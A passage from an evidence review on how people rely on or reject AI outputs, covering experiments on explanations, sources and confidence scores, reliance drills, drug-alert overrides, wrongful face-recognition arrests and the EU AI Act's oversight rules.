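These participants had better grounds for changing their minds than the E-meter's users did. If half of the labels on happy and sad faces are wrong, the labels contain no information about which faces are happy, and a system can't learn the difference from them. But the sample was good evidence only if it represented the full dataset, which supposedly contained almost 10,000 images. Participants couldn't check whether it did, and a company could easily pick a flattering sample.

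Chen and Sundar advise designers to advertise the credibility of the training data, not just performance figures such as accuracy. That may well increase trust, but users who want to know how often a system is right would learn more from a measured accuracy rate.

Some participants also saw how the AI classified four faces, two of White people and two of Black people. The table gives the estimated trust in its competence, out of 7, for people who found the training data more or less credible:

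| What people saw of the AI's performance | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| **All four faces right** | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| **White faces right, Black faces wrong** | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

Credible training data greatly raised trust in the AI's competence when people had no other information about it, but hardly at all once they had seen it fail on both Black faces. The links from credible training data to emotional trust and willingness to act did not depend significantly on what people had seen. Chen and Sundar warn that people may therefore keep trusting a biased system "blindly" in these two respects. The averages don't suggest blind trust, since willingness to act was 3.06 out of 7 and emotional trust was 2.59, both below the middle of the scale.

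Penn State's summary of the study, *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, adds that people's emotional connection with the system and desire to use it did not fall after they saw biased performance. The published analysis doesn't establish this, because it tested whether credibility and trust were still related, which they could be even if everyone's trust had dropped.

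Some faults in training data are harder to see than a wrong label on a smiling face. Chen, Jang and Sundar ran three more experiments with 769 people, reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). In some versions of the training data, the happy faces were mostly White and the sad faces mostly Black, so a system might learn to use race as a sign of emotion. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants saw no bias until the AI misclassified people. Black participants were more likely to notice it, especially when the sad faces were Black.

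The researchers asked whether the system treated racial groups equally, so some people may have seen the imbalance without realising it would affect the results. Either way, looking at the data did not give people an accurate idea of what the system would do.

### Comparing what people believe with how a system performs

Two experiments from 2026 measured beliefs alongside performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) used a program much like the E-meter. It classified the sentiment of sentences from the words in them. The 200 participants predicted its answers and rated how predictable they found it. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each word had contributed to the answer, shown as coloured highlighting or a bar chart. The researchers also made some versions less consistent by adding random noise to the values the program gave to words.

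| | How predictable people felt the program was | How often they predicted it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of explanation** | Higher with highlighting than with bar charts | No detectable effect |
| **Random noise** | No detectable effect | Lower with noise |

Highlighting and bar charts showed the same information, but highlighting made people feel they understood the program better. Noise made the program harder to predict, but people didn't notice. How predictable people found the program barely correlated with how well they predicted it (0.05). Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants could tell for themselves whether a sentence was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program.

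People who saw highlighting also trusted the program less than people who saw no explanation. This resembles the lower ratings from satisfied E-meter users who saw coloured words, but Schuff and colleagues didn't measure expectation violation, so they can't confirm that visible mistakes caused the lower trust.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam, along with a language model's answers. They chose problems that participants could hardly check. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and judged whether each was correct.

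People who saw only the answers judged 57% of them to be correct. The figure was 66% among people who also read an argument for the answer, and 64.5% among those who read the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering. In every group, half the answers were actually correct, so the extra text moved people's beliefs further from the truth. But with 25 people in each group, differences of seven to nine points could be due to chance.

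A much larger difference appears among the people who read reasoning traces. When they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it hadn't. The published figures imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the first set of cases and 44% of the second. A trace that seemed helpful was therefore weak evidence that the answer was correct, but people treated it as very strong evidence. Part of the gap may exist because people who already believed an answer found its trace more helpful.

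Both experiments support the finding that people's beliefs about a system can change more than its performance justifies, or stay the same when its performance changes. They don't show whether transparency usually raises or lowers those beliefs. The direction probably depends on whether users can recognise mistakes in what they see. The E-meter's users knew their own feelings and spotted misjudged words at once. Most of the participants given exam problems couldn't find an error in a page of physics, so fluent reasoning tended to persuade them.

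The measured effect of transparency also depends on which question people are asked. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), explanations that highlighted parts of an image made people rate the AI as more reliable but did not significantly change how accurate they thought it was. Even with a plain accuracy figure, volunteers in the tissue task still overestimated the AI's error rate.

### From belief to action

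None of the E-meter studies asked people to make a decision based on the reading. A person who rated the random gauge "slightly accurate" might have ignored it if it had indicated that they should see a doctor. Chen and Sundar measured what they call "behavioral trust" with three questionnaire items about willingness to act, but participants never had to act on the AI's output.

More accurate beliefs don't necessarily lead to better decisions either. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The models are now old, but the experiment is useful because participants in the multiple-choice version also had to choose an answer themselves. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the model but no better at telling its right answers from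 its wrong ones.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording of the explanation, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's own calculated confidence. Here people's estimates were much closer to the truth, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most had little knowledge of the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. The experiment also gave them no way to seek more information, as a doctor could by ordering another test or asking a colleague.

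## Whether explanations and confidence scores help people reject wrong labels

An explanation can help people reject a wrong label by exposing the mistake. A confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely its label is to be right, can help by showing which labels to check. Researchers test both ideas by giving people the same labels with and without the extra information.

*Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, by Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt, summarises an experiment they published in 2020. They asked 200 people to classify short texts as positive or negative with the help of an AI's labels, and paid them for each right answer. Some also saw the most relevant words highlighted, such as "wonderful" in a positive text. Others saw a confidence score, such as 65% or 98%, and some saw both.

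With this extra information, people followed the AI less often and made more mistakes as a result. Many of the AI's correct labels came with low confidence scores, which led people to reject them. If a score of 65% is accurate, the label is right about two times in three, so rejecting it reduces mistakes only for someone who is right more often than that.

Biessmann and colleagues also report that people made up to six times more mistakes by following wrong labels than by ignoring right ones, and that transparency often didn't help them recognise the AI's errors. The ratio is weak evidence about transparency, because it rises with any kind of reliance on the labels. Nora, the invented participant who judged 100 tissue samples, followed 13 wrong labels and rejected six right ones, a ratio of about two to one. Someone who copied every label would follow 20 wrong ones and reject no right ones,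 yet would be almost as accurate as Nora. A better test would compare how many wrong labels people follow with and without the extra information.

### Explanations that make people agree more

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

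Earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions, but only when the AI alone outperformed both the people and the best human-AI team. With such an AI, anything that makes people agree with it more often tends to make them more accurate, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

Some medical studies have a similar problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was right. A participant who copied every AI answer would have got a perfect score, so the improvement in accuracy is not evidence that explanations help people reject wrong advice.

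In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases. The AI's suggestions significantly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which patient details mattered most did not increase that influence. Whether the explanations changed a doctor's prescriptions was unrelated to how useful the doctor said they were.

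A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The final 0.8-point gain could be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations came last. These overall figures don't show how the surgeons did when the AI was wrong.

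### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice people make by weighing effort against benefits, rather than an unavoidable bias. If someone has to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage. Most people then have little reason to study the explanation, and many will accept the AI's answer without checking it.

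If checking always reveals the right answer, a simple version of this account is:

Check if the effort of checking < chance that the label is wrong × value of avoiding the error

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and a right answer earns 50 cents. Checking a label is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. That falls to a fifth of a cent if a right answer earns one cent, or to one cent if it still earns 50 cents but only 2% of labels are wrong. So as a system improves, its explanations have to be easier to check for people to bother with them.

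Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people, using mazes that measured 10, 25 or 50 cells along each side. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. Participants first practised with feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes.

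Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

Without the path, people followed more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. Adding the path made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, but clearly reduced overreliance in large ones. The published estimate for large mazes is a reduction of 1.74, apparently in log-odds, which would lower a follow rate of 50% to about 15%. This fits the account, because tracing a path takes only slightly less effort than solving a small maze, but far less than solving a large one.

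When the AI gave the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", people followed about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation. To check the directions, they would have had to trace them through the maze one step at a time.

In another experiment, 114 people earned one cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They also followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. Payment had helped only a little in the experiments on film details, where people had no good way to check what the AI told them.

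Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer, which suggests that people don't follow labels they know to be wrong. But each person saw only about three wrong answers, and the experimenters knew where the AI had gone wrong. A working system that could detect when its path crossed a wall could choose another exit instead of leaving the user to find the mistake.

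The mazes also differ from most tasks because a path that crosses no walls proves the answer. Highlighted words can't prove that a text is positive, and a coloured patch on a brain scan can't prove that there is a tumour, so the user still has to judge. This could explain why explanations helped the neurosurgeons so little.

The account is harder to test outside the mazes. Unless the effort of checking an explanation was measured beforehand, defenders of the account can always say that an explanation failed to help because it took too much effort to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted that paths would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, but the evidence was too weak to confirm this.

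In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop relying on after-the-fact explanations and have experts verify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The maze results suggest that explanations can still be useful when they give people a quick way to verify a prediction.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

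Links to sources are a more practical way to check answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 308 people and 12 difficult yes/no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw prepared answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both.

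| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67% | 78% |
| **Explanation** | 78% | 83% |
| **Links** | 73% | 68% |
| **Explanation and links** | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave no explanations or links, people followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. On these questions, Theta's wrong answers usually sounded more plausible.

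Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong. Links made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

The best option for overall accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. In this experiment, people given only links were right 53% of the time, compared with 48% for people given only explanations. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had followed its answers at the same rates, they would have been right 72% of the time with explanations and 69% with links. A company that measured only its users' accuracy could therefore prefer explanations without noticing that they made errors harder to catch.

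Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened links for only 28% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation. Those checks may still explain why the follow rate for these answers fell by ten percentage points. A drop of that size could happen if about a third of the people who looked at a source changed their minds. In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it.

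However, the links were unusually good. Kim and colleagues found that all of them led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, whereas research they cite shows that chatbots and AI search engines often give inaccurate sources. Some participants also said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, so poor links could raise trust without helping people catch the error.

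Three of Theta's explanations contained evidence against its own answer. For example, it answered "yes" to the question about Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil at about half the total. People still followed 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Because there were only three contradictory explanations and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

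### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score takes almost no effort to read, but users can't easily tell whether it is accurate. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

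In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told each group whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated (as confident on average as it was accurate) or overconfident. They also gave feedback on ten practice photographs.

| | Average confidence | Switched to a wrong label | Switched to a right label | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not told about calibration** | 60% | 30% | 17% | 6.5 points |
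| | 70% | 28% | 27% | 11.9 points |
| | 80% | 41% | 27% | 7.2 points |
| **Told about calibration** | 60% | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| | 70% | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
| | 80% | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |

*The switches appear to be shares of all wrong or right labels, including labels that already matched the participant's first answer.*

In the first experiment, people switched to 41% of the overconfident AI's wrong labels, compared with 28% for the well-calibrated AI. They did not switch to more of the overconfident AI's right labels, perhaps because they were already accepting most of the corrections available. People working alone got 65% of the photographs right, so only about a third of the right labels could have corrected a mistake. When the AI was underconfident, people passed up corrections they would otherwise have accepted.

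Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing between "unconfident", "well calibrated" and "overconfident". They had received no feedback, and over ten practice photographs an AI with 80% accuracy would on average make only one mistake fewer than an AI with 70%, so the result doesn't show that they were careless.

When the researchers told people that the AI was overconfident, 74% correctly described it that way. The group switched to fewer wrong labels but also to fewer right ones, so their gain in accuracy barely changed (p = 0.62). They also trusted the AI's predictions less (4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2), although the predictions were just as accurate.

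A sensible response would have been to subtract ten points from each confidence score and keep using the AI. The researchers may have encouraged a stronger reaction by illustrating overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a 20-point gap, twice the real one.

Li and colleagues recommend better calibration, but calibrated scores help people find errors only if they are lower when the label is wrong. An AI that is right 70% of the time and shows "70%" beside every label is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores don't help people decide which labels to reject.

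### Confident accusations of lying

Higher confidence does not always make people accept an AI's label. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true. A simulated lie detector rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants gave their own ratings on the same scale. The AI was 89% accurate for one group and 54% accurate for the other, and both groups knew how accurate their AI was.

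When the AI rated an account as a lie, participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. When it rated an account as true, their ratings were only five points closer to "lie". The gap between participants' ratings and the AI's grew as the AI became more confident, especially when it rated an account as a lie. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations.

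Part of this pattern follows from how they measured it. Someone who always goes halfway from zero to the AI's rating would answer −5 when the AI gives −10, a gap of five points, and −25 when the AI gives −50, a gap of 25 points. The second gap is five times as large, although the person gave the AI the same weight both times.

The averages look much like this, but with a lean towards believing people. The AI's ratings were about 25 points from zero on average, so participants' ratings must have averaged roughly +20 after a rating of "true" and −5 after an accusation of lying, which means they still agreed slightly with the AI's accusations on average.

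If the system is looking for lies, an accusation is a positive label, and people discounted positive labels more than negative ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest this is because people assume others are honest and because accusing someone has negative social consequences. But nobody judged the accounts without the AI, so we can't tell whether people distrusted accusations or generally tended to answer "true". The results also combine right and wrong labels, so they don't show whether people were better at rejecting false positives than false negatives.

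Participants relied too little on the AI that was 89% accurate. Given a random pair of one true and one false account, the AI would rate the true one higher 90% of the time, and the participants who used it would do so 76% of the time. Everyone saw confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better without them.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true, as estimated by the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted these scores to be accurate at every level of confidence, so about 80% of the statements given a score of 80%, for example, were true. Participants knew this, could search the internet, and earned 35 cents for each right answer.

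In the first stage, 1,501 people were right about 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got right by following the AI every time. But they did much better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. When the AI's score was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI.

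Agarwal and colleagues attribute this underreliance mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement, not to doubts about the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the score was 50%. This is reasonable under the cost-benefit account, since checking is less useful when the label is less likely to be wrong. But it means that people give the least attention to the AI's most confident errors. With an overconfident AI, people would put too little effort into checking labels.

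In the second stage, the researchers compared five arrangements:

| What participants did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judged every statement without a score from the AI | 68.9% |
| Judged every statement with the AI's exact score | 72.3% |
| Judged every statement with a low, middle or high score | 72.5% |
| Judged only the uncertain statements, with the AI's exact score | 74.9% |
| Judged only the uncertain statements, without a separate score for each | 74.7% |

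*In the last two rows, the AI classified the remaining statements, and the figures cover all statements.*

The confidence scores improved people's accuracy, and showing them as three levels worked as well as showing exact percentages. People who saw exact scores consulted outside sources for 63% of the statements, compared with 69% for people who saw none, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort did little harm. The experiment compared scores with no AI help, so it doesn't show how much better a score is than a plain "true" or "false".

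For uncertain statements, the scores made almost no difference. A score near 50% is a reason not to rely on the AI, but it doesn't help people find the answer. Participants in this experiment could at least look up the answer, unlike those in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, letting the AI classify every statement would be almost as accurate as the best division of work between people and the AI. Better confidence scores can't help much on this task because people can add so little to the AI's accuracy.

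### When transparency helps, harms or makes no difference

Showing people evidence helps them reject wrong labels when checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Highlighted paths in large mazes and links to good sources both helped in this way. The error also has to matter enough to make checking worthwhile. A confidence score can help if it is lower for wrong labels and people have a better way to reach an answer, such as their own knowledge or a search engine.

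Fluent explanations and inflated confidence scores can do harm by making a label more convincing without making it easier to check. Transparency can also make people reject too many correct labels, as happened when Schmidt and colleagues showed low confidence scores beside correct answers and when Li and colleagues told people that the AI was overconfident.

Explanations do little to help people reject wrong labels when people can easily do the task anyway, or when checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task. For example, a doctor who sees which part of a scan influenced the AI still has to decide what that part shows.

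Explanations probably help less with false negatives than with false positives, because when a system marks nothing, the user has nothing specific to check. This is an inference from how the tasks work, not an experimental result.

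## What is known from systems in real use

In the experiments, a wrong answer harmed nobody, and wrong labels were far more common than in most working systems. To find out what people do when wrong answers can do harm and wrong labels are rare, an organisation can plant test items in everyday work, or researchers can study records of real errors.

### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airports have long mixed test items into live screening. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictitious. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag itself. The fictitious items also help keep screeners alert, because real bombs are so rare that screeners might otherwise stop expecting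 them.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these insertions, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fictitious items appeared in 2.9% of bags. In covert tests at the airport, people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners, who caught 79% of the items. Screeners whose detection rate for fictitious items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real one.

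Planted items can reveal who is good at the real task, but they make everyone look better at it than they are. Screeners found a larger share of the planted items than of the real ones, perhaps because some of the planted images look artificial or become familiar.

Threat image projection measures vigilance, not deference to a label. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study that used it to track attention during a shift. When the workload was high, detection began to fall after ten minutes. The machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automated explosive detection, so a screener who missed a fictitious bomb had overlooked it without being misled by a label.

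An airport could adapt the method to test whether screeners defer to the machine. On a machine that marks suspected explosives, it could project an image of a bomb and leave it unmarked, as a planted false negative. If screeners missed more of these bombs than they did on machines that never mark anything, they would probably be taking the lack of a mark as a sign that the bag was safe.

### Reliance drills

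Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose "reliance drills" in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a drill, an organisation secretly puts errors into some of an AI system's outputs during normal work and records whether the user rejects them. Many companies already do something similar when they send employees fake scam e-mails to see who falls for them.

The main example is a group of doctors who use an AI to draft replies to patients. The organisation first chooses a kind of mistake that is important enough to affect a patient's health, but not so obvious that anyone would notice it. The AI then inserts a small piece of wrong medical information into perhaps one draft in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the e-mail system blocks it before it can harm anyone, and the organisation flags the doctor as possibly overreliant.

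Afterwards, someone explains the drill to the doctor. If many doctors fail, the organisation can offer training, add checks or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

A drill measures something close to the follow rate, not what the doctor would have written without the AI. That matters little if the planted mistake is one any competent doctor would avoid, but a great deal if the question is hard. A doctor who rejected every draft would pass every drill, so the organisation also needs to record how often people reject correct drafts.

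Planting a mistake in one draft in a thousand reveals little about any individual doctor. A doctor who answers 50 e-mails a day for 240 days a year would meet about 12 drills, and one who catches 90% of such mistakes would still have a 72% chance of failing at least one drill in a year. Buser and colleagues found that it took roughly 100 fictitious items per screener for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people rather than luck. For decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 items on average. These numbers are only a guide, because doctors may differ from one another more than screeners do, but drills this rare would be more useful for assessing a department than an individual doctor.

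More frequent drills would increase the risks that Hunter and colleagues describe. Employees may become anxious about being tricked, reject good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. A planted mistake could also reach a patient. The proposed safeguards include keeping drills away from emergencies, letting doctors suspend them, and checking afterwards for harm. For work such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment, where people may behave less naturally.

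A drill could compare the two kinds of error in real work, but false negatives would be more dangerous to plant. A false mark on a scan might waste some of a radiologist's time, while hiding a correct mark could leave a real tumour untreated if the safeguards failed. Hospitals would therefore find it easier to test responses to false positives, although false negatives did more consistent harm in the reader studies.

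Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 questions alone, with AI advice, or with drills, in which the AI advice includes one or two planted errors followed by feedback. They don't yet have evidence that the drills reduce overreliance. The trial would test this, and also whether the drills make students reject too much good advice.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

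Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously. Clinicians do not trust these warnings blindly. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies, gives a pooled estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

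The usual explanation is the "cry wolf" effect, although many of these alerts are not strictly false. The two drugs may interact, but the doctor may already know this and plan to watch the patient. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overriding an alert.

Overriding such an alert can be good judgement, but it is disuse when the alert would have helped. The evidence on how often that happens is poor. Estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies examined what happened to patients.

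A high override rate doesn't show that doctors are independent of the software either. A doctor could dismiss most alerts and still count on the software to catch a dangerous prescription. An alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, so the doctor has a decision to defend, but when no alert appears, nothing prompts a second look. In the prescribing experiment that withheld alerts, participants overlooked more errors than people who had no software.

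### A face-recognition match in Fargo

Police have made the opposite mistake with face recognition, which searches a collection of photographs for people who resemble a suspect. In Fargo, North Dakota, detectives were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to take tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case and ran the photograph on a fake ID through their own software. It pointed to Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, and West Fargo police passed the lead to Fargo.

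According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had submitted surveillance camera pictures as well as the photograph from a fake ID. The photograph on a fake ID may not show the person using it, so the match was not reliable evidence of who had been in the bank.

Other checks could have exposed the mistake. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before her arrest. Her lawyers say in a statement included in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) that they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had been in North Dakota. Lipps was arrested in July 2025 and released on Christmas Eve, after bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of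 the crimes. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that part of her detention was for alleged probation violations in an unrelated case.

PPC Land reports that a detective compared Lipps with the suspect and wrote that her face, build and hairstyle appeared to match, so this was not literally blind trust. Her lawsuit claims that her face, build and tattoos were visibly different. If she is right, the software's suggestion may have changed what the detective saw, as the labels seem to have done in the tissue task. Prosecutors and a judge also accepted that there was enough evidence for a warrant, according to FindLaw. West Fargo's police had the same lead but decided they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone.

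The software may not have made an error. If Lipps really resembled the photograph on the ID, the result was correct for West Fargo's search, but Fargo's detectives used it to answer a different question. Similarly, in Miami, software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's surveillance video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Vernau was a customer who had cashed a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud.

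The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), which describes Vernau's case, found that police often skipped checks. Of the 23 police departments whose records were detailed enough to judge, 15 had arrested people on the basis of an AI match with no independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. Some of those people may have been guilty, so this is evidence that police relied on the matches, not that the matches were wrong.

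One of the 15 was in Florence, Kentucky. In November 2026, a federal judge allowed the wrongly arrested man to sue the detective. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Showing a facial recognition match to a witness is a weaker check than it seems, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. A witness may pick the same innocent person for the same reason. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, an article by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union, attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to photo line-ups tainted in this way.

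Detectives and doctors may respond so differently because accepting a drug alert means reconsidering a prescription, while accepting a match can close a difficult case. Doctors also see many unhelpful alerts, whereas a detective may never learn that a match was wrong. But nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two groups, and the available records are very different. Hospitals log every alert, while the evidence on matches comes from news reports and lawsuits, which mostly cover those that put innocent people in jail.

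### Counting cases of overreliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, looked for such failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They used three language models to classify, from titles and descriptions, whether each of 1,339 incidents involved people relying on AI without adequate checking. The three models unanimously flagged 147 incidents, or 11%.

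That count is rough. One of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. About 30% of the incidents that the models counted as overreliance did not qualify, and the models missed about 30% of those that did. If the error rates in this sample held for the whole database, the models would have missed about 200 cases, more than they found. The sample is an unreliable basis for this estimate, because Ibrahim and colleagues describe half of it as positive cases but report a positive rate of 37%. They recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

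The models also used a broader definition than most experiments do. An incident could count if an organisation let an AI make a decision alone, even without evidence that a person would have decided better.

### What the records leave out

A better count still wouldn't tell us what share of wrong outputs people follow, because nobody knows how many they caught. Yu and Wessler list 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States. That would mean police followed 70% of false matches if they had seriously considered 20, but only 0.14% if they had considered 10,000. A detective who discards a false match usually leaves no public trace, and few departments keep records of their searches.

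The number of arrests is uncertain too. The list omits the man in the Kentucky case, and The Washington Post notes that most states have no law explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose that they used face recognition.

The records also can't show what would have happened without the software. Witnesses misidentified innocent people long before police had face recognition, and some of these investigations might have gone wrong anyway.

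Above all, the records provide little evidence on whether false positives or false negatives matter more. A person wrongly arrested because of a false match has every reason to complain, but if the software fails to find the culprit, the case may just remain unsolved. Override rates cover only the alerts that appeared, not the dangerous drug combinations the software missed. Incident databases probably also contain few cases of underreliance, because a doctor ignoring a correct warning doesn't look like an AI failure.

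### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in policing, education and employment. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and remain aware of automation bias.

The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

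These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment moved the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and that other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duties themselves.

Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias but sets no limit on how many wrong outputs people may follow. Awareness may not be enough. General warnings gave mixed results in the tissue task, and several American police departments made arrests that their own written warnings about face recognition should have prevented. An organisation could use reliance drills to check whether its staff act on what they know, but the article doesn't require such drills.
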